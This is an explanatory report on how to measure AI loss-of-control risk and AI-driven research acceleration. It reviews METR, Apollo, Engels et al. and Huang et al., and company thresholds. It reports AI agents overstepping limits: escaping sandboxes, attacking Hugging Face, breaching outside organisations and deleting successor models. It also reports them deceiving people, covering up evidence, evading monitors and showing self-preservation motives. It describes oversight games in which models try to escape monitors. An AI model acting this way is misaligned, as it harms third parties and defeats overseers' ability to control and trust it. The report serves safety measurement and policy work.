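A company can define its verbal risk grades without claiming to measure anything precisely. This would address the fair objection that a made-up probability is worse than a verbal grade because it suggests knowledge that nobody has. The company could state that "low" means a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of sabotage that its staff can't reverse, and reviewers could then argue about whether the evidence supports that range. American nuclear regulators did something similar in 1986, when they set numerical health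 objectives alongside their qualitative safety goals.

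## The case for measuring misbehaviour and loss of control directly

Some researchers think that direct observations of how AI systems behave and how firmly people control them are better metrics for loss of control than capability scores, which leave out whether an agent would try to escape. For example, Apollo Research can only check the claim that no model inside OpenAI has tried to subvert its safeguards if someone has looked for attempts and counted them.

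Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that people can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring several earlier states.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes conditions in which a single malfunction could cause a serious loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, on whether AI agents could run without permission inside the companies that built them. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers models that interfere with the training of their successors. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists deleting successor models among the behaviours AI systems have already shown.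 In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want to estimate the probability that people fail to control a much stronger AI.

| State | Definition | Proposer | How people would observe it | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment of a misaligned model | A highly advanced system has enough ability, access and permissions that one malfunction, such as misalignment, could cause a serious loss of control | Apollo Research comes closest, with its "state of vulnerability" | Reviewing where systems run and what they can access | None |
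| Unsanctioned operation outside oversight | A set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission | METR, as a "rogue deployment" | Tests of agents, records of incidents and checks of company safeguards | None, only a conclusion in words |
| Sabotage of successor models | A model deletes its successors or interferes with their training | Anthropic, and the Institute for Security and Technology as an observed behaviour | Staged tests and records of what agents do during AI development | None |
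| Irrecoverable loss of the ability to correct or shut down a system | People can't regain control | Engels and colleagues, as the event whose probability they want to estimate | Only afterwards, so they use simulated contests | Failure rates of 48% to 91% in the contests, which aren't forecasts |

The proposers don't estimate how often any of these states would lead to a catastrophe. Some of the states are also harder to observe than others. A misaligned model that behaves well whenever it is watched looks just like a safe one, so nobody can be sure whether a company has deployed a misaligned model. Apollo Research avoids this problem by asking how much damage a model could do if it malfunctioned, which depends partly on what it is connected to.

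### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control vary widely. Some include failures that already happen, while others cover only superintelligent AI. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It compared them by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. It then proposed three degrees:

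- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to identify a national-level event.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Apollo Research's categories help a regulator separate an agent that deletes the wrong files from one that disables a power grid. But they leave out the case that matters most for loss of control. If AI systems permanently took power from people without killing them, the outcome would be too persistent for Bounded and not severe enough for Strict. Apollo Research calls the categories approximate and gives no probabilities for them.

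Apollo Research's "state of vulnerability" is closer to a metric that a company could use today. Society could reach this state if companies give powerful systems too much access, if the systems expand their own access, or both. Apollo recommends controlling the setting in which a system works, the tools and connections it has, and the actions it may take without asking, none of which requires understanding the model's goals. A company could count how many of its agents can change their own permissions, for example, or how many work on critical infrastructure. Such a count would measure exposure to loss of control but give little indication of how likely a malfunction is.

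Apollo Research thinks that once society is in this state, loss of control would eventually happen unless countermeasures keep working. Every change to a system's abilities or access is another "roll of the dice". It therefore advises avoiding or delaying the state as long as possible.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies look for signs that an attack is coming, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants to apply their method to AI. The institute distinguishes *indicators*, behaviours that could in theory signal loss of control, from *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. Analysts can agree on the list of indicators in advance and then report which ones have appeared.

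The Institute proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The evidence then determines a warning level.

| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
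| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The levels could help technical staff and executives agree on a response before a crisis. According to the Institute, the world was already past level 1 when it published them, because all seven indicators had appeared in real use as well as in experiments.

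Deciding on a higher level is harder. The Institute's summary doesn't specify whether level 4 requires all of its conditions or only one. If one is enough, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because it caused real harm and involved many agents working together without permission. But the agents were taking part in an evaluation, and evaluations belong in level 1. The scale relies on tests staying separate from the real world, which stopped being true within months.

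The warning levels also depend on how many people use AI and how hard anyone looks for incidents. If the number of agents doubles and each is as safe as before, analysts should expect twice as many incidents and may raise the warning level. Raising it could be right, since the total danger has risen too, but it wouldn't mean the models had become less safe.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them as agents. Inside a company, a model may have broad access before the public sees it. METR thinks repeating such an assessment of a whole company is a much more promising way to track misalignment than assessing one model at release.

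METR broke the risk of a rogue deployment into whether agents could start one, whether they would try, and whether they would succeed against the company's safeguards. It judged their ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the agents' everyday work. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

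To judge whether agents would try, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and graded each on two scales. *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment or taking resources it wasn't meant to have. *Deceptiveness* is how much it did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent that breaks out and immediately reports it would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, while one that stays within its permissions but invents a test result would score the reverse.

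The two scales make the incidents comparable while still showing that some are more serious than others. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Both findings matter because an agent could break out of its environment either to cheat on a test or to take control, and these are very different motives.

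METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The July attack is relevant to this conclusion, although the agents involved were initially running in an authorised evaluation. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. As METR had expected, the agents didn't stay hidden once people were investigating. But OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack to its agents, which suggests that how quickly a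 company starts looking matters as much as how well an agent hides.

METR gave no probability for its conclusion, and terms such as "minimal" and "significant scale" leave room for disagreement. The conclusion is still easier to test than a grade such as "low risk", because a single hidden deployment that survived a serious investigation would refute it. METR has since turned the exercise into a proposal for developers, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It recommends analysing a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, how much AI is speeding up research, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. If a company trains its models against every incident it catches, the number of incidents might fall because the models have improved, or because they have learned to avoid only the behaviour that people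 notice.

### The probability that oversight fails

Engels and colleagues want a number comparable to the limits on aircraft accidents and reactor core damage. They study *scalable oversight*, in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger, untrusted ones, and measure how often the supervision works.

They treat each case as a contest between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, the AI that tries to defeat it. Both get Elo ratings, the system chess uses to rank players. The chance that the Guard wins is:

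P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Each model also has a general Elo rating, based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues measured how general ability translates into skill at each game, because greater general ability helps more in some games than in others.

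The study used four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two AI debaters who argue opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

In Debate, more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters were no more persuasive. The results in Backdoor Code were less encouraging, because attackers improved faster with general ability than defenders did. However, the stronger attackers mainly wrote more code that worked, and were no better at hiding the flaw in working code. A company designing oversight could therefore choose tasks in which the overseer gains more from general ability.

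Engels and colleagues then asked whether people could oversee a very strong AI through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every link does. For example, if two links each worked 80% of the time, the chain would succeed 64% of the time, which is better than a single link that spans the whole gap and works half the time. In games that favour the stronger AI, adding links doesn't help.

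They estimated that, at a gap of 400 general Elo points, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

Engels and colleagues call the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the *Compton constant*. The name comes from an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. They note that informal estimates for AI range from negligible, according to the researcher Yann LeCun, to 10–20%, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that some are higher.

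If a society takes this risk repeatedly, the constant also determines how long it can expect to keep control. With probability *p* of permanent failure each time and an interval τ between attempts, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If a 10% risk of losing control is taken once a year, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about six and a half years. At 1%, this takes about 69 years. Taking the risk half as often doubles both times, so regulators could help by limiting how often it is taken, even if they can't reduce the risk each time.

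But the researchers instructed the Houdini, the stronger AI, to defeat oversight, so the games measure only how often oversight fails against an AI that is trying to defeat it. The Compton constant also depends on how likely a real system is to try, which the games don't measure. If oversight failed 90% of the time against a hostile AI, but only 1 system in 20 were hostile, the chance of losing control would be 4.5% per system.

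Results from games such as Wargames may also be poor estimates of the real risk. In that game, models with higher general ratings were no better at escaping, possibly because they all used similar strategies. Playing the role of an escaping AI is also very different from actually escaping. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest repeating the work with realistic training and control methods before using the results to estimate that risk.

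### A behavioural score and staged failures

Huang and colleagues' score, from November 2026, includes what the overseer contests leave out. It borrows an idea from criminology, that people do harm when they have a motive, the ability and weak supervision. They scored 13 AI models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and multiplied the three:

Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

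For example, a model with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get about 0.11. Because the scores are multiplied, a model with no misaligned motive gets zero however capable it is.

The three factors contain 13 aspects, which the team measured with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks:

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
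| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattacks, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, sabotage of controls |

To find out whether the score predicts anything, the team staged failures in contained environments. They wrote scenarios in four domains:

- *Autonomous misevolution*, in which a model changes itself beyond what people have authorised.
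- *Malicious competition*, in which it undermines other agents.
- *Covert scheming*, in which it pursues a hidden objective while appearing to comply.
- *Cooperative subversion*, in which several AI systems together get around restrictions.

Each domain had five scenarios with 20 variations apiece, making 400 cases in total. In one scenario, an agent on a shared computer was running out of memory and could free some by ending another agent's work. After each case, an older model, GPT-4.1, reviewed what the agent had done. The team counted a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and the reviewer missed it.

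Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, so differences in the score account for about 70% of the variation in failures. With so few models, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it is probably too narrow because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The score was worse at predicting which scenarios a model would fail, with a correlation of 0.57 overall and between 0.51 and 0.64 within individual domains. A company could therefore use it to decide which model needs closer attention, but should be more careful about using it to decide which kind of failure to prepare for.

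The best evidence for measuring behaviour directly comes from comparing models of similar ability. GPT-5.2 had comparatively low failure rates, while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, a difference Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. Models were generally good at recognising their situation, with an average score of 0.71, but much less inclined to sabotage controls, at 0.21. Google's stealth capability level depends on a model's ability to behave in these ways, but these results suggest that capable models differ greatly in their willingness to do so.

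The 13 models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but these are not probabilities of losing control. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the staged cases, well above any model's overall score, and neither its failure rate nor its score measures how it would behave in ordinary use. Averaging also hides some dangers, because a model that always sought power but showed none of the other four motives would score only 0.2 on motive.

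Huang and colleagues also used the score to choose remedies for Qwen3.5-27B. Further training aimed at the model's worst motives cut failures from 32% to 25%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. Telling the reviewer which kinds of evasion to expect cut failures only to 30%, and combining the two remedies cut them to 22%. The reviewer's extra information reduced failures by 11 percentage points in malicious competition and 5 in cooperative subversion. Because the average fell by only 2 points, failures must have risen in at least one other domain, so the reviewer may have become worse at noticing kinds of evasion it had not been told to expect.

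Staged failures can show that a model is able and willing to do something harmful in some circumstances, and they let researchers compare models or test a remedy under the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often a model would do it unprompted. Some instructions pushed the models towards failure. In a covert scheming case, the instructions described keeping a hidden copy of a hacking tool as part of the job, so a failure there may show obedience more than a hidden goal. The score also shares components with the scenarios, because the team built every scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion.

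Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as reporting that this recognition has become more common. Leading instructions would make the measured failure rate too high and test recognition would make it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies and to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents.

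### Counting the incidents of 2026

By August 2026, the incidents included attacks on real organisations. Because nobody had staged these, they are valuable as precursor data, meaning evidence about events that might come before a disaster. Calculating rates from them requires knowing what to count and how many opportunities there were for such incidents to occur.

According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. An analyst could count this as one incident, as 700 agents, or as a rate of 58%. The rate would be very misleading as a forecast, because the agents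 were talking to each other and their decisions weren't independent once a few had started.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). That count is hard to interpret without the number of evaluations, since three breaches in 100 would be alarming and three in a million would suggest a rare fault. Counting entries in public databases can also understate the number of attacks, because one entry may cover several. For example, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers events at two companies.

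The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a much better denominator. It ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations between 25 and 28 July 2026 and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one case, according to Scientific American, an agent tried to get code accepted into a software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

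The overall rate is 10 out of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the data would be consistent with a rate of roughly 4% to 15%. But the rate differed greatly between models. Scientific American also reports that there were seven models and that both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with recorded actions must have been Mythos 5. If AISI had divided its runs evenly, Mythos 5 would have had about 17, and its rate would be around 50%. If it had 60 of the runs, its rate would be 15%. The five models with no recorded actions could still have rates of a few per cent each, which so few runs could miss.

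The runs may not have been independent either. Agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so an early failure could have made later ones easier. The number of tasks is unclear, since AISI's summary describes one challenge, while its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), describes two.

The rate also comes from unusual test conditions. AISI had asked the agents to solve hacking challenges and deliberately given them internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol was running without the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Extrapolating the 8% to ordinary use would imply that a company with a million agent sessions a day causes 80,000 attacks on strangers daily. The data are more useful for comparing models under the test conditions, though that comparison requires the number of runs for each model. Huang and colleagues didn't score Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6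 Sol, so these runs can't test whether their method would have identified Mythos 5 as the riskier model.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, whose writers expect AI to change society gradually, argues that the incidents were mainly security failures. In its view, known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI hadn't used them. If so, the number of incidents partly measures how careless companies are. Better isolation could cut the count to almost nothing without changing the models' tendency to overreach, and giving a well-behaved model more access could raise the count.

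The newsletter's writers also find it reassuring that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and that the public learned of the behaviour while it was far from causing serious harm. This supports their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible gradually. But the record includes only agents that were caught, so clumsy agents would dominate it even if more careful ones existed. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

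Companies hold most of the missing information, such as how many agents they run, how long the agents work and how much of that work anyone reviews. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run a long assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, complains that outside evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. The number of agent-hours may look commercially sensitive and have no obvious connection to misalignment, but without it outsiders can't turn a list of incidents into a rate.

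## The case for watching how much AI speeds up AI research

A company's counts of its agents' misbehaviour describe models that it will replace within months. If AI makes research faster, the counts will go out of date sooner. Some developers therefore also want to track the pace of progress. One measure is the *research acceleration multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI progresses with AI systems doing research than it would without them.

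The argument for watching acceleration closely is that, although it harms nobody directly, several dangers could soon follow and people would have less time to prepare for each. Anthropic warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Google considers research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or wider disruption.

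Suppose safeguards against a dangerous ability take eight months to build, and models normally reach the ability a year after the first warning signs. The developer has four months to spare. If the pace of progress doubles, models reach the ability after six months, and the safeguards are two months late. This could happen with biological weapons, cyberattacks and model escapes at once, and the same staff would have to deal with all of them.

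AI could also speed up safety work. OpenAI expects automated research to strengthen alignment research and the defence of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). If the safeguards in the example also took half as long, the developer would have two months to spare instead of four. But AI may not much shorten the time people need to pass a law or complete an outside review. The argument for watching acceleration is strongest if safety work speeds up less than the rest of AI research.

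### From automated research to loss of control

In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, the company discusses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI argues that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could lose practical control over its development. In a passage quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it warns that AI might then drift further from human goals and threaten people. The argument has six links, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

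- *AI systems do much of the research work.* Companies have observed this in their own laboratories. OpenAI says that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.
- *This speeds up AI progress as a whole.* Outsiders have partly observed this, though they disagree about how large the effect is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold for doubled progress by July.
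- *Better models speed up research even more.* This is a prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects it, as reported by Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.
- *Safeguards and oversight fall behind.* This is mostly an argument. The closest observation is Anthropic's admission, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of that filing.
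- *People lose practical control over AI development.* This is an argument about the future. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".
- *AI systems cause a catastrophe.* This is also an argument. OpenAI offers the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, but InfoCom notes that the company doesn't link the attack to self-improvement.

The observations all concern the early links in the chain, so they are better evidence that research is accelerating than that acceleration leads to disaster. If the first two links hold and each of the other four has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If each of the four has an 80% chance, it is 41%. These probabilities are invented, but nobody has measurements that would rule out either the 50% or the 80%.

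METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This is consistent with a doubling in the pace of research being an early warning, which must come before the danger to be useful, but also with such a doubling having little to do with catastrophe.

Acceleration also differs from core damage in a nuclear reactor because companies want it. OpenAI, for example, lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals. A developer that crosses an acceleration threshold has usually achieved something it was aiming for, and may be reluctant to treat it as a warning.

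### Anthropic's definition and its revisions

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with one level for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

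Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement. The difference matters because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, for example, doubling their productivity would speed up progress by only about 40%, and doubling the rate of progress would require four times the productivity.

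Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has the fullest definition. Anthropic counts a "dramatic acceleration" if all of these hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.
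- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a baseline year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power to train models and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81×. An 18× scaleup would be twice the baseline figure but only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

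If computing power still grew 3× in that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81×, which is three years of progress at the old rate. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress, the part of research it most directly affects. A company could also reach 81× by using 27 times as much computing power and improving its algorithms by the usual 3×, but Anthropic wouldn't count this because the extra progress would come from spending.

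The comparison with past progress can raise the threshold further. If Anthropic expected 9× a year without AI but had once sustained 12× a year over three generations, it would need to reach 144×. Measuring past progress over at least three generations keeps one unusually good model from setting the baseline.

In July, Anthropic also decided that its threshold would not be crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if it were much faster than it would be without AI. For example, progress might fall to half its old rate as other sources of improvement ran out, and AI might bring it back up, giving a research acceleration multiplier of 2. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI, so there would be no strong grounds to expect runaway progress.

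This makes sense if the main worry is speed, because developers would have as much time to build safeguards as before. It is less reassuring if the worry is that people will stop understanding the research, since AI would be contributing half of the progress in this example, and that kind of dependence can grow without breaking a speed limit.

Anthropic's other test partly covers it. The company also considers the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would meet the test, even if Anthropic hadn't replaced anyone. But a company could automate most of its research, and understand much less of it, long before its models could replace every researcher.

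### OpenAI's and Google's definitions

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The threshold is based on researchers' productivity, a measure Anthropic ruled out in April. The three days of agent work for each day of human work seem to exceed one assistant per researcher, although a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a good engineer's.

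OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development, and it has two indicators for this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 sped up to four weeks, so the original step must have taken about 20 weeks.

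OpenAI's threshold, five years of progress in one, is far higher than Anthropic's doubling. From Anthropic's baseline of 9× a year, it would be a scaleup of about 59,000×. If the lagging indicator needs three months of evidence and each generation takes four weeks, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before confirming that the indicator had been met. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier notice, but OpenAI doesn't specify how to recognise one.

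At the High level of AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only strong security. It says it should by then have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical, but doesn't make this a condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, criticizes the framework for not requiring safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a High self-improvement model internally. This gap in requirements matters because a company where AI had doubled the pace of progress could be above High but well short of Critical.

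Google also has two levels. A model reaches *ML R&D acceleration level 1* (ML is machine learning) if Google has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. Google doesn't specify how large the speedup must be. A model reaches *ML R&D automation level 1* if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.

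Google can reach the acceleration level only after progress has sped up, whereas Anthropic can cross its threshold based on a forecast. Google may assess both levels using tests and its own record of speeding up research. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try much harder than Google to get research help from a model, whereas hackers or terrorists might try much harder to misuse one.

Google also worries that someone who stole a model at the automation level, and had enough computing power, might quickly reach abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. It therefore recommends stronger security for the acceleration and automation levels than for weapons or cyberattacks. On a scale from the research organisation RAND, it recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, but says the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

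### What each threshold measures and requires

| Threshold | What it multiplies | Baseline | Required duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0 | AI progress, by 2 | 2018–2024 | One year | Same company plans as in 3.4 |
| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | Aggregate progress, by 2 | Expected rate without AI and fastest past rate over three generations or more | None for the doubling | Security research, records of AI development, alignment assessments, reports with outside review |
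| Anthropic 3.4, substitution | Nothing; models could replace all research staff | Cost within a factor of 5 | None | Same as for acceleration |
| OpenAI High | Staff productivity, by one assistant per researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None | Strong security |
| OpenAI Critical | Speed of a model generation, by 5, or a superhuman research agent | 2024 | Several months for the speed-up | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
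| Google acceleration | Aggregate progress, "substantially" | Historical rates | None | Security level 3, and a safety case before outside or high-risk internal use |
| Google automation | Nothing; a model could replace any AI research team | Comparable cost | None | Security level 4, and a safety case as above |

A speed-up could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. If AI doubled the pace of progress for a year, Anthropic would probably consider its threshold crossed and Google might, but the speed-up would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

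The responses differ just as much. Google requires a safety case for using the model, but not for developing it further. Anthropic's plans include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt protections that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around, but it won't commit to adopting them on its own.

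Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations after it crosses the threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that cannot make that argument.

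### Changes since July 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that the model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. The February definition was based on what one model could do, so Anthropic has since moved much of the test from the model to the company as a whole.

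Version 3.4 was still the policy on Anthropic's website when Zinner wrote on 12 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over AI development. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported on OpenAI's rewrite of its framework. OpenAI doesn't appear to have finished the rewrite by the start of December, so its 2025 definitions of High and Critical still stand.

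The newest proposal tries to limit the loop directly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait would add 10% to a generation that takes 20 weeks and 50% to one that takes four. With a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model helps build the next could have at most about four generations a year. A waiting period can therefore cap runaway progress without measuring the acceleration, although someone still has to decide which models count as new.

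## Whether the speed-up of AI research can be measured, and whether it indicates danger

A company that wants to know whether AI has doubled the pace of progress has to estimate how fast progress would be without AI's help. Nobody can observe that, so companies report things they can measure, such as how much code AI writes or how much faster their researchers think they work. Converting those figures into a research acceleration multiplier requires several assumptions, and different plausible assumptions can put the same company above or below a threshold.

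### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, and AI agents mostly speed up the search for algorithms. If the two contribute equally, as in Anthropic's illustration, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the pace of algorithmic progress has to triple for the pace of total progress to double.

Making researchers three times as productive probably wouldn't achieve this. People working on the same problem duplicate some of each other's work, and they all need chips to run their experiments. If algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour, researchers have to become nine times as productive to triple it. The general formula is:

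Speed-up of total progress = (1 − s) + s × p^λ

Here *s* is the share of progress that comes from algorithms, and *p* is how many times as productive researchers have become. The exponent λ is 1 if algorithmic progress rises in proportion to research labour and 1/2 if it rises with the square root. The last three columns give the productivity researchers need for total progress to double:

| Share of progress from algorithms | Required speed-up of algorithms | λ = 1 | λ = 3/4 | λ = 1/2 |
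|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4× | 4× | 6.3× | 16× |
| One half | 3× | 3× | 4.3× | 9× |
| Two thirds | 2.5× | 2.5× | 3.4× | 6.3× |

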